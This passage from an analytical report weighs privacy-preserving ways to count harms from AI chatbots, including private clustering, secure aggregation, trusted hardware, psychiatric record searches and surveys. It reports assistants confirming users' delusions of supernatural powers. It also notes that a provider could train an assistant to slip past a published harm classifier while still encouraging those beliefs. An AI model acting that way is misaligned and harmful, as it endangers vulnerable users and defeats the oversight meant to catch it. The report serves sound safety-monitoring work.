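| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

Even "high privacy" is a fairly weak guarantee, since e^5 is about 148. At that setting, Urania missed 92% of the topics. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. Between the two weakest settings it fell by only 11%, yet the share of topics found dropped by more than a third. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically leaves out certain types of conversation, but they could not tell which. This is the paper's most worrying result for anyone looking for harms, because unusual conversations are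 the most likely to go missing.

The descriptions did better in other tests. A language model that compared pairs of summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but when it scored them separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The preference scores can also miss mistakes. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the question under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", probably because "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

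In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) later tested Urania by asking analytical questions about 10,000 artificial chats. With ε at 1, 65.3% of the statements in the answers based on Urania's output were correct, but the answers included only 17.7% of the findings they should have contained. The test favours the researchers' own system, SHIP, which receives the questions in advance, while Urania is meant for open exploration. Still, a regulator could easily mistake a harm's absence from Urania's output for evidence of safety.

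To test for leaks, Liu and colleagues made sets of up to 100 artificial conversations, including one sensitive medical conversation in half of the 200 runs, then tried to tell from the summaries which runs included it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.53 against Urania, with a total ε of 21, and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. This is weak evidence that Urania is safer, because the attack hardly worked on either system and chance could explain the difference. Annamalai and colleagues tried a stronger attack on a deliberately vulnerable version of Urania. The diseases they extracted were correct 15% to 51% of the time with ε at 25 and 58% to 100% of the time with ε at 50, compared with 100% for Clio.

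### Urania and image generation

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (November 2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania on a much larger scale, to 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people created or edited images with Gemini, Google's assistant. They sorted the conversations into about 800 clusters, leaving out clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, and had software answer 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation. For example, in nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images, users asked for people in the picture.

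They report a total ε of at most 0.04 for all their statistics, far lower than in any of Urania's original tests. Random sampling helps make this possible, because an outsider doesn't know whether a given conversation was in the sample. If a provider analyses a random 1% of conversations with an ε of 1, the overall ε is only about 0.017. The guarantee again applies to individual conversations, not users.

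The study shows that a provider can answer many questions about a very large service without staff reading any prompts. The same yes-or-no method could count conversations in which an assistant confirms a delusion. However, the researchers could not check the software's classifications by reading the conversations, and they describe their results as directional. Such results are good enough for learning which painters people like to imitate, but for a rare harm, an unknown number of false positives could make the count meaningless.

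The study would also have been unlikely to find a new harm, because the researchers removed conversations that didn't fit their categories and kept recreational clusters only if they matched trends already known from the press, social media or blogs. This was a reasonable way to study known trends. Urania analysed only text, so if somebody uploaded two photographs and wrote "make this look like this", it could not tell what they were trying to do.

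### Can a fixed keyword list reveal a new harm?

A fixed list can reveal that something has changed but will rarely show what. If hundreds of users began to believe that a chatbot had given them supernatural powers, Urania might pick "spirituality", "health" and "relationships" and produce a cluster about personal wellbeing. An analyst might notice that the cluster had tripled, but nothing in its description would suggest delusions.

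In one version of Urania, software privately selects several thousand keywords from the conversations, and a language model then cuts them to about 200. The model is instructed to prioritise common and representative words, so it could cut a word linked to a rare harm even if that word had passed the privacy threshold.

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system that avoids the fixed list by taking keywords directly from the data. A language model chooses five keywords for each document in its own words, and the system keeps those whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. It then turns the surviving keywords into topics, sorts the documents into them, and repeats the process within each topic. It doesn't use private clustering, which was the weakest part of Urania. If the privacy budget is too small for any keywords to survive, the model suggests topics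 from its general knowledge.

In tests on six public collections of text, including bank customers' questions and film reviews, Calliope's topic descriptions fitted their contents better than Urania's, even though Urania had twice the total privacy budget. Calliope cost more to run, at about $175 rather than $40 for a million short requests. New words still have to reach the minimum count, and Cohen and colleagues say distinguishing real new trends from noise without exhausting the privacy budget remains an open problem.

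SHIP combines the two approaches. It looks for categories in the data, then uses a language model to suggest others that might be missing. The suggestions don't draw on the rare conversations that the threshold excludes, so they need no minimum count. This could work well for harms that a model can suggest without examples from the data, such as an assistant encouraging someone to stop taking medication.

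However, Chen and colleagues found that SHIP has trouble with sequences. They used it to find the most common paths from first topic to last in artificial conversations that moved through several topics. Even with ε at 10, it recovered mainly the short paths, because a long path can be rare even when every topic in it is common. A slide into delusion, from homework to past lives to special powers, is one such sequence. An analyst could avoid the problem by defining the whole pattern in advance as one yes-or-no question, such as whether a user's beliefs became steadily more grandiose.

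Such a list of questions can be long, because the noise depends on how many categories one person can add to, not on the length of the list. Suppose a provider lists 1,000 harms, counts each user under the most serious one that applies and sets ε at 1. If none of the harms has occurred, there is about a 2% chance that noise will push any count above 10. Providers could therefore include harms that seem unlikely, along with every new one from voluntary reports, published cases or posts. If the London girl's parents had reported her case, a regulator could have asked the provider to add "assistant tells user they have supernatural powers" to the list. The provider could then have counted it in new conversations and in any old ones it still had.

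## Counting on devices and in encrypted services

All of these counts require the provider to hold the conversations. When an assistant runs on the user's phone, or in a trusted execution environment (TEE) that the provider cannot see into, the provider has no logs to analyse. It can still get a total if the phone or TEE analyses the conversations and releases only sums.

### Adding up answers that nobody can see

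Suppose three phones each hold the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether an assistant encouraged the user this week to stop taking medication. The answers are 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means yes. A university and a charity each run a server, and they want to count the yes answers without learning anyone's answer.

Each phone splits its answer into two numbers between 0 and 10, called shares, and sends one to each server. The shares add up to the answer modulo 11, which means that dividing their sum by 11 leaves the answer as the remainder. One phone, whose answer is 1, picks 7 at random for the university and sends 5 to the charity, because 7 + 5 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1.

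| User's answer | Share sent to the university | Share sent to the charity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Total, modulo 11: 2 | 8 | 5 |

The university's shares add up to 19, or 8 modulo 11, and the charity's add up to 16, or 5 modulo 11. The two organizations publish the 8 and the 5, which add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. This means two users answered yes.

The university learns nothing from receiving a 7, because the phone would have been just as likely to pick 7 if that user's answer had been 0. It would then have sent the charity a 4. A real system uses a modulus larger than the number of users, so that the total cannot reach it and start again from 0.

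*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) starts from this scheme, a simple form of secure aggregation. The scheme keeps answers private only if the servers do not collude. If the university and the charity compared the 7 and the 5, they would know that user's answer. With more servers, users are protected as long as at least one server is honest. A hacker or court order that reached every server would expose users' answers, so separate organisations should run the servers, ideally in different countries.

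The simple scheme also lets one user corrupt the total. If the third phone sent the charity an 8 instead of a 3, its shares would add up to 17, or 6 modulo 11, and the published total would be 7. Neither server could detect this, because an honest phone could also have sent an 8.

Prio adds a proof that each answer is valid. A yes-or-no answer *x* must satisfy *x* × *x* = *x*, which is true only of 0 and 1. The false answer of 6 fails, because 6 × 6 = 36, or 3 modulo 11. The phone does this multiplication and sends each server a share of the working. The servers exchange a few hundred bytes to check the working without learning *x*. With a realistically large modulus, an invalid answer has almost no chance of passing. The method is fast enough for long lists of questions. In a test with 434 true-or-false questions, each user's device computed for only 26 milliseconds.

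The proof cannot detect a phone that sends valid shares of 1 when the truth is 0, although such a phone changes the total by only 1. Prio doesn't protect the total from dishonest servers either. If the university published a 6 instead of an 8, the total would be 0, and the charity could not tell. A provider that would benefit from a low count should therefore not run any of the servers.

Prio also publishes the exact total unless the operators add noise. An attacker who controlled every phone but one could subtract the known answers and learn the remaining one. To prevent this, each server can add noise to its own total, so that one honest server is enough to protect everyone. With ε at 1, adding noise at two servers instead of one raises the standard error from 1.4 cases to 2, which hardly matters in a count of thousands.

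Prio can only add up answers, so other software has to read the conversations and produce those answers. Cryptography is not yet a practical way to keep that reading private. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, note that language models running under cryptographic protection take hundreds of seconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word). A small model on the user's phone can read the conversations privately, but it is less accurate than a large model and can slow the phone down.

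### Google's system, step by step

In October 2025 Google announced a system that runs the language model in a TEE instead. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The phone first selects the data for a task and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process the data and the privacy settings they must use. It then fetches an encryption key from a key service that runs in its own TEE. Before using the key, the phone checks a hardware-signed fingerprint of the key service's software to confirm that the TEE is genuine and is running the expected program. It also checks that this software and the access policy appear in a public log. The phone encrypts and uploads the data only after these checks pass.

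The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that the access policy allows, and only if they are running in TEEs. One program contains a language model, which reads each upload separately and answers a question about it. The software resets the model before the next upload so nothing carries over. Another program sums the answers, adds noise and releases the totals. The key service also limits how many times Google can count the same upload, to keep within the privacy budget.

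Anyone can download the published source code, compile it and compare the fingerprint with the one in the log. Google cannot secretly give one user's phone a different policy, because the phone will reject any policy not in the log. Outsiders can confirm which program is running, but somebody still has to read the code and notice any mistakes. The fingerprint also has to cover everything that matters. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) advises developers never to trust data that the fingerprint leaves out.

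Google uses the system in Recorder, its speech transcription app for Pixel phones. The app uploads some transcripts from users who have turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025, *Toward provably private insights into AI use*). Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion parameters, sorts the transcripts into topics such as reminders and business meetings.

*Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* (Tandon, 2026) reports that the production system still ran without specialised AI chips and handled up to about 100,000 inputs at a time, and that models with more than 20 billion parameters remained a challenge. If each input covered a different user, a batch of 100,000 would include about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, at OpenAI's estimated rate, but only about one person with a harm that affects 1 in 100,000. Counting rare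 harms would therefore require many batches.

Cheu and colleagues acknowledge several gaps:

- An operator who cannot read the data may still learn something from side channels, such as the length of an encrypted upload, the time a program takes or its pattern of memory use.
- Someone can submit fabricated uploads. The noise stops an attacker from using them to expose a real user, but it does not stop thousands of fake phones from making a count wrong.
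- Outsiders can't verify deletion. The key service erases its keys after a set time, which makes the uploads unreadable, but it relies on a clock that the operator controls.

The system also assumes that the hardware maker does not collude with Google. Lagzdin and Ramage give ε as 1 for each user, but according to the technical paper, the software treats each upload separately. The guarantee therefore applies to each user as a whole only if their phone uploads once per count.

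A more serious problem for counting harms is that the access policy fixes the noise but not the question put to the language model. Google can change the model's instructions often, because the noise protects users whatever the question is. But an outsider couldn't tell whether Google had asked about delusions or only about "unusual beliefs", or whether it had changed the wording halfway through the year.

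### What changed in 2026

A later version of the system could solve this problem. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that trains models for Google's phone keyboard and includes the full text of the program in the public access policy. The operator can still load some settings and processing steps privately while the program runs, so a regulator would have to require the question to be in the published part.

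The same paper shows how much a count can depend on which phones take part. Google's older training system needed phones to do much of the work while they were connected. Over 38 days it used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, and phones that were available often or at unpopular times were more likely to be included. The new system, in which phones upload once and the servers do the rest, collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. A harm counter built on the older method could have given a biased rate even if nobody had declined to take part.

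In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) add secure aggregation as another layer of protection because researchers regularly find new side channels in TEEs. Each phone sends one encrypted message. Small groups of phones hold pieces of information that together unlock the noisy total but no individual answer. An attacker who broke into the TEE would find only encrypted answers and the total.

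Because this protection keeps any model on the server from reading the uploads, the phone has to classify the conversations itself. Google is applying the method to SafetyCore, an Android service that supports safety features on the phone, such as warnings about unwanted content.

### A counter for one listed harm

A system for counting harms from AI assistants could use the same parts as these systems, which Google designed for other purposes. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often an assistant confirms users' beliefs that they have supernatural powers. Once a week, software on each phone checks whether the assistant did this on at least two of the past seven days. The phone then sends a 1 for yes or a 0 for no through a system like Prio. Every phone on which someone used the assistant that week sends an answer, so sending one doesn't reveal a problem. The regulator publishes the noisy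 total with the number of phones that answered, which is the denominator.

To count each user once, software has to link that person's chats. The phone can do this if it stores them. In a service whose chats disappear, the trusted execution environment (TEE) where replies are generated could classify each conversation as it ends and send the result to the phone, which would keep a tally for the week but no text. The tally could still reveal something sensitive to a parent or partner who searches the phone, so the app should encrypt it and delete it after sending the answer.

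A week is too short to show a change like the London girl's, which took three months. The phone could keep a weekly score of how grandiose the user's beliefs seem, and the question could be whether the score had risen over the past three months. This would be harder to do on a server. In an example from Daly and colleagues, the decryption keys expire after 30 days, so no program could combine three months of uploads.

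Because the provider benefits from a narrow definition of harm, clinicians who don't work for it should write the definition, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, such as a fantasy game in which the user plays a wizard. An independent group could then build the classifier and publish it so that anyone can test it. But the provider could train its assistant to avoid the phrases that the published classifier detects while still encouraging the beliefs. The group should therefore keep some test conversations secret and recheck the classifier with them whenever the assistant changes.

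### Measuring errors without reading the cases

The classifier's errors are the hardest part, because nobody is allowed to read the flagged conversations to weed out false alarms. Gascón and Raykova write that totals let engineers measure the "true positive" rate of safety models without seeing content. That seems feasible when users can tell whether a warning was right, as they often can with a scam message, but it won't work for someone who is convinced they have supernatural powers.

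As with stored logs, one option is to test the classifier on chats that volunteers let clinicians read, although volunteers may not resemble other users.

A larger model in a TEE could also recheck a random sample and release only noisy totals. Lagzdin and Ramage describe a similar arrangement for Recorder, where a model in the TEE can grade the phone's summaries. Suppose the phones flag 100 people in the sample, the larger model flags 90, and 60 people are in both groups. At least one classifier must be wrong about each of the 70 people flagged by only one of them. But the two may also make the same mistakes, so even perfect agreement would not prove them right.

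Comparing versions of the assistant avoids part of the problem. Suppose the provider randomly gives 5 million users a new version and leaves another 5 million on the old one. The counter records 36,000 yes answers for the new version and 30,000 for the old. Chance would explain a difference of only about 500. If the classifier makes false alarms equally often in both groups, they can't explain the extra 6,000 either, even if most of the 30,000 are false. The comparison fails if the extra yes answers are false alarms triggered by the new version's writing style, though the secret test conversations could help detect this. The comparison also can't reveal a harm that both versions cause equally.

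### When users decline

Suppose that 7 million of an assistant's 10 million users take part and the counter finds 4,200 cases, a rate of 0.06%. The total for all users would be 6,000 cases if the other 3 million have the same rate, or 9,600 if their rate is three times as high, and the count doesn't show which figure is closer.

Users' refusal to send data could easily be related to the harm. For example, a user who has come to believe that the government is watching them is likely to turn off anything that sends data, however well it protects privacy.

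Recorder includes only people who opt in, while keyboard users are included in training unless they opt out. For a harm counter, including users by default seems better, provided that the app explains the count plainly and makes it easy to refuse. If only 10% of users opted in, the estimate would depend almost entirely on guesses about the other 90%. The regulator should publish the share of users who take part and investigate if it suddenly falls.

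A provider could lower the measured rate by adding a million fake phones that always answer no. To prevent this, the servers could require each phone to present an anonymous credential, which proves, without identifying the user, that the phone is running a genuine copy of the app. But if the provider issues the credentials, an outsider would need to audit how many it issues.

### What Apple and Meta can learn

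Apple and Meta already run AI services designed so that the companies cannot read what users send. Neither company's documents describe a mechanism for counting harms, but they specify what information leaves the protected machines.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that the servers delete each request after answering it and have no general logging system. They can release only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance. Apple's privacy notice lists the approximate size of the request and response, the features used and the time taken. In June 2026 Apple began running some of these requests on Google's servers, and *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the privacy requirements remain the same.

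Apple can count requests but would struggle to count the people who send them. Each request carries a single-use credential and passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address. If someone in a manic state sent 1,400 messages in two days, Apple couldn't distinguish them from messages sent by 1,400 different people.

Meta first used Private Processing for WhatsApp tools such as summaries of unread messages. In May 2026 it used the system for a full assistant, which Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* calls Incognito Chat. The chats disappear by default, and Meta says it cannot read them. Meta can see that a user has opened Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026), so it could at least count the users.

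The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) lists what leaves the TEE. Meta receives approved types of log messages, error reports with sensitive details removed, and numerical counters, such as how busy the processors are. If the assistant needs current information, it also sends a web search in readable form through Meta's ordinary servers. Each search is at most 100 characters long and doesn't include the user's name, and users can turn searches off. Searches could hint to Meta at what some people are discussing, but conversations that need no outside facts would not produce any.

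In *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, Chan (2026) quotes the head of WhatsApp as saying that when a conversation becomes dangerous, Incognito Chat's assistant will steer the user towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and eventually stop responding. However, Meta designed Private Processing so that its staff cannot infer what any classifier in the TEE has decided, even from the amount of data passing between programs. The assistant could therefore stop responding to thousands of suicidal people without Meta learning how many.

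Meta could count these cases without reading any chats, because it already has a way to export numbers from the TEE. But the ordinary counters would be unsuitable because Meta collects them from individual machines and exports them without noise, so an increase of one on a machine with little traffic could reveal something about one user. Meta would need to combine harm counts from many machines and add noise before anyone saw the total.

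Users can also export evidence themselves. WhatsApp offers a report, off by default, that includes the text sent to Private Processing, the response and details of the software that handled the request. Those details would make it easier to attribute a harmful reply to a version of the product. The report leaves out messages that are no longer available. It also may not cover Incognito Chat, because the overview lists only summaries and writing suggestions as types of request.

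All of this depends on outsiders being able to check Meta's software. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the public log in May 2026 and found that 30 were still in their initial state and 10 had not been set up at all. As TechRepublic notes, this raises doubts about whether outside checking was working at the time, but it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

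### Does a harm counter make the assistant an informant?

Someone who chooses a private assistant may feel betrayed to learn that software on their own phone is classifying each conversation for a regulator. They might stop confiding in the assistant even if they accept that nobody will see the result. A government that can require a count of delusions could also later require a count of people who discuss abortion or plan protests, and a software update could replace the weekly total with an alert that names the user.

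Apple faced this objection in 2021, when it announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with known images of child abuse. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

Apple's plan would have let the company identify an account after enough matches, whereas a harm counter produces only noisy totals. Lagzdin and Ramage argue that even a question written to single out one person would not reveal that person's answer. This is a good reply to the fear of exposure, but more than totals leaves the phone. Secure aggregation sends an encrypted answer, and Google's October 2025 system sends the encrypted transcript. Users have to trust that the servers aren't colluding or that the TEE is secure.

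The reply also doesn't deal with the growing list. In the October 2025 system, Google could ask a new question about transcripts people had already uploaded, within the limit on reuse. An accurate total can also harm a group without exposing anyone in it, for example if it leads the police to a town where many people discuss illegal drugs.

A harm counter is probably justified for severe harms if users can see the current question and refuse to answer it, and if any new question requires public notice and applies only to later conversations. These rules should be written into both the law and the published program, so that phones would reject any question missing from the public log. They would not stop a government willing to change both, but such a government could order companies to scan phones even without a harm counter.

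The same protection prevents anyone from using the count to help a particular person. If the London girl's phone had sent a 1, no doctor or parent would have known. The phone could still show her a message or suggest that she talk to someone, without telling anybody else.

### Models that run locally

These methods don't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. The Gemma model that sorts transcripts in Google's TEE is also free to download, and Google learns nothing from people who run it themselves. Download counts make a poor denominator, because some people may never use the model they download and others may share one copy with a whole household.

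The developer could supply a harm counter with the model, but the model is a file of numbers, and the user chooses the program that runs it. People who run a model locally for privacy are especially likely to choose a program without a counter. The makers of popular programs could offer a voluntary counter, but its totals would provide little information about people who had modified a model to agree with everything they say.

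Local models do have one advantage for investigators, since a downloaded copy stays the same. If a family finds both the model and the chat history on a relative's computer, an investigator can give the same messages to the same model years later, whereas a provider may have retired the version behind an online assistant. This helps investigators judge a single case, but to count other cases, researchers would have to start with people who have become ill and ask which AI models they were using.

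## Health records, surveys and consenting panels

A hospital that treats someone for psychosis records the diagnosis regardless of whether the patient was using ChatGPT or a model on a home computer. Medical records can therefore contain evidence of harm even when no AI provider has any. Searching them is a form of active surveillance, which means looking for harms in a defined population instead of waiting for reports.

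### One question, many databases

Two American systems do this for vaccines and medicines. The CDC set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with health organisations that keep records of their members' care. The FDA's Sentinel system, which grew out of a 2007 law, relies mainly on insurers' records of prescriptions, diagnoses and hospital stays. Both systems leave the records with the organisations that hold them and send queries there.

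Suppose the FDA wants to know whether a new sleeping pill causes seizures. Every participating organisation has converted its records to the same format, so one program can run on all of them. A coordinating centre writes the program, specifying who counts as a new user of the pill, what counts as a seizure, and how many days to search after the first prescription. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers and sends back a table of totals, such as 6 seizures among 41,000 new users aged 18 to 44. The centre then adds up the totals from all the organisations.

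If the total looks worrying, each organisation can read its own patients' charts to check whether the patients had seizures. A harm counter that uses secure aggregation doesn't allow this check, because nobody can trace its total back to a case. However, the health-record approach gives patients weaker privacy. Its totals usually contain no added noise, some studies need records of individual patients with the names removed, and patients depend on contracts and security rather than on a mathematical guarantee.

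### Looking at the data every week

The Vaccine Safety Datalink checks new vaccines weekly. Like the betting test for reports, its method has to allow for repeated looks. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe the test that the Datalink uses to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. If analysts have seen *c* events and expected *μ* from the background rate, and *c* is the larger, the statistic is:

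*c* × ln(*c*/*μ*) − (*c* − *μ*)

For 12 events where 4 were expected, the log-likelihood ratio is 12 ln 3 − 8, or about 5.2, so the data are about 180 times as likely if the product triples the risk as if it has no effect.

The analysts compare the result with a critical value, which depends on how long they planned to keep looking. Kulldorff and Silva measure that length in expected events. The critical value is 3.63 for surveillance that stops at 20 expected events, and 4.32 for surveillance that stops at 1,000, the longest they list. A result of 5.2 is a signal under either plan. With 4 events expected, a signal under the shorter plan would have required at least 11 events. A single test at the same 5% level would have required only 9, so checking every week raises the threshold by two events.

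The same paper shows how large a population an AI study would need. At the hypothetical background rate used earlier, 100,000 young users would be expected to have 20 first psychotic episodes in a year. If an assistant doubled the risk, the test would signal within that year 92% of the time, on average after about four months. If it raised the risk by half, the test would signal only 45% of the time. Extending surveillance to 100 expected episodes would raise that to 98%, but would take 500,000 users for a year or 100,000 for five years.

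A single early case can trigger the test if almost none were expected. Kulldorff and Silva recommend requiring a minimum of three to six events before the test can trigger, which often makes detection more likely and faster.

These calculations assume that the expected number is right. If an assistant's users were already prone to psychosis, and analysts should have expected 7 episodes instead of 4, the statistic for 12 episodes would drop from 5.2 to 1.5. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) combines the sequential test with a correction for such errors. The correction uses outcomes that the product cannot plausibly cause, such as ingrown toenails. If an assistant's users also seem to have more of these than expected, the comparison is biased, and the analyst can estimate by how much.

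### Drug use is on record, assistant use is not

A Sentinel query works because pharmacies record when each patient collected a drug. No hospital or insurer has a similar record of who used an AI assistant. Researchers could already use the same databases to count first psychotic episodes among young people, but they could not tell which patients had used an assistant, let alone which product or version.

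Clinics can ask patients directly about their chatbot use. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) added questions about chatbots to the entry form of a German psychotherapy clinic for six months. Of 1,048 new patients, 812 answered, and 30.1% of those had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Asking was evidently feasible, and the patients who didn't answer were similar in age and sex to those who did.

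Doctors could also ask patients about their AI use in conversation and record the answers. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking how patients use AI, why they use it, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. The answers would make much better notes than "uses ChatGPT", which could describe a student summarising lectures or someone who spends the night discussing a divine mission. The paper recommends adjusting the questions to the patient and the time available. This is sensible for care, but surveillance needs a few fixed questions for every patient, so that doctors don't find only the cases they already suspect.

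Patients forget how much they used an assistant, and some won't say. With their consent, a provider could send the clinic a weekly record of minutes used and the model version, without any conversation text. For assistants whose providers keep no logs, the patient's phone could supply the minutes. Researchers should request consent before anyone falls ill. Comparing even a few thousand of these records with the same patients' answers would show how far to trust the answers of everyone else.

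*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time an AI model used in medical care runs. Each record has nine fields: technical details such as the time; the model and its version; the user; the patient concerned; the input; the model's intermediate work; the output; what happened afterwards; and any feedback. If the user is a doctor or patient, the record should include their health-system identification number.

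The researchers tested MedLog in four places. The largest pilot, in New York, produced 2.9 million records about 791,319 patients from a model that predicts whether people will attend appointments. The records showed that the model performed worse in severe weather. In an intensive care unit in Bern, 16.5% of a warning system's alarms came within an hour of admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending those alarms. The log also revealed a fault that staff could not have seen. The system rated patients' risk as lower when they had gone many hours without a laboratory test, even if they were about to deteriorate.

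Unlike the private counting methods, linking full conversations to health records keeps everything under an identifiable person, together with what happened to them next. This suits hospitals, which already hold the patient's history and choose the software. For consumer assistants, it would create a store of intimate conversations that users have reason to fear. Recording only the date, duration, product and software version would fill the gap in the health databases. Even that would show who talks to an AI romantic companion at 4 am, so it should be voluntary. For most purposes, asking every patient fixed questions and checking the answers against usage records from volunteers would probably be good enough.

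### Searching psychiatric notes

Researchers have no record of which patients use chatbots, so they have searched clinical notes for incidental mentions of them. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a Danish study of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. The researchers searched 10.7 million notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings suggested by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients, including 11 with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots in potentially helpful ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

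Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg", and the search results support him. Only 0.23% of the Danish patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, while 30.1% of the German patients surveyed reported using one for their mental health. The German survey was later and covered different patients, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Østergaard also attributes part of the rise in mentions over time to growing awareness among staff.

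Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their psychosis. Chatbots appeared to have intensified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and set off new symptoms in 3 who had previously been healthy.

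The 28 patients are 0.013% of the total. This figure is not comparable to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although Bergson and colleagues write that it "converges with" that estimate. Their figure is a share of psychiatric patients over more than three years, depends on what doctors wrote down, and covers only cases in which the chatbot seemed to do damage. OpenAI's figure covers users in a single week, whatever the cause of their symptoms. The Danish study is a fairer comparison, and its 11 patients with delusions were 0.020% of its total. The similar shares in the two studies may reflect how rarely psychiatrists in both countries write about chatbots as much as how rarely chatbots cause harm.

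Of the 28 patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis who had used chatbots for neutral purposes such as finding recipes. People may be especially vulnerable at the start of the illness, but doctors also search hardest for an explanation then, and may not look for a new one in someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years. Similarly, 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period was more than half of the study, and both chatbot use and doctors' awareness of chatbots grew during it.

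### What surveys can measure

Surveys reach people who have never seen a psychiatrist. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, questioned a nationally representative panel of Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. Of the 1,009 who responded, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8 million young people nationwide. Of these users, 63.3% had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. A reporting system that relies on parents and doctors could therefore cover only a small minority of these users.

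About 92% of the users rated the advice somewhat or very helpful. But of the 197 German patients who answered a question about personal crises, 121 had used a chatbot during one, and 82 of those said it had not helped. A chatbot can fail to help without doing harm, and neither survey asked people directly whether a chatbot had harmed them.

Estimates of use also depend heavily on how the question is worded and who is sampled. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who use AI for mental health ranged from 3% to 70%. To get denominators for harm rates, a regulator should ask a representative sample the same question every year and also ask which product people use.

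Even a perfect questionnaire can't count rare harms in a sample of about 1,000 people. If 0.07% of young people had a psychotic or manic crisis involving a chatbot, McBain and colleagues would have expected to find 0.7 cases. If one respondent in 200 reported a crisis by mistake or as a joke, the survey would record about five false cases. Surveys are much better suited to common problems, such as lost sleep, quarrels with a partner or bad financial advice.

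### Trials of chatbot use

If a survey finds that chatbot users are lonelier, chatbots may be making people lonely, or lonely people may be more likely to use chatbots. A randomized trial can distinguish between these explanations because it assigns products to people at random.

MIT and OpenAI ran one of the largest trials of chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for 28 days under one of nine conditions. Each condition combined a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) with a type of conversation (set personal topics, set impersonal topics or topics the participant chose).

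By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge. People who chatted for longer ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes a day, so this finding is a correlation, like those from surveys.

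The comparison between voice and text is also less reliable than it looks. Voice users did better on loneliness and dependence in an analysis that held chatting time constant, but the voice versions led people to chat for longer, about 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day in the two voice versions against 4.4 for text. Controlling for something the treatment changed undoes part of the benefit of random assignment.

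Another trial had a comparison group that did not use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and a month later the word games were more habit-forming.

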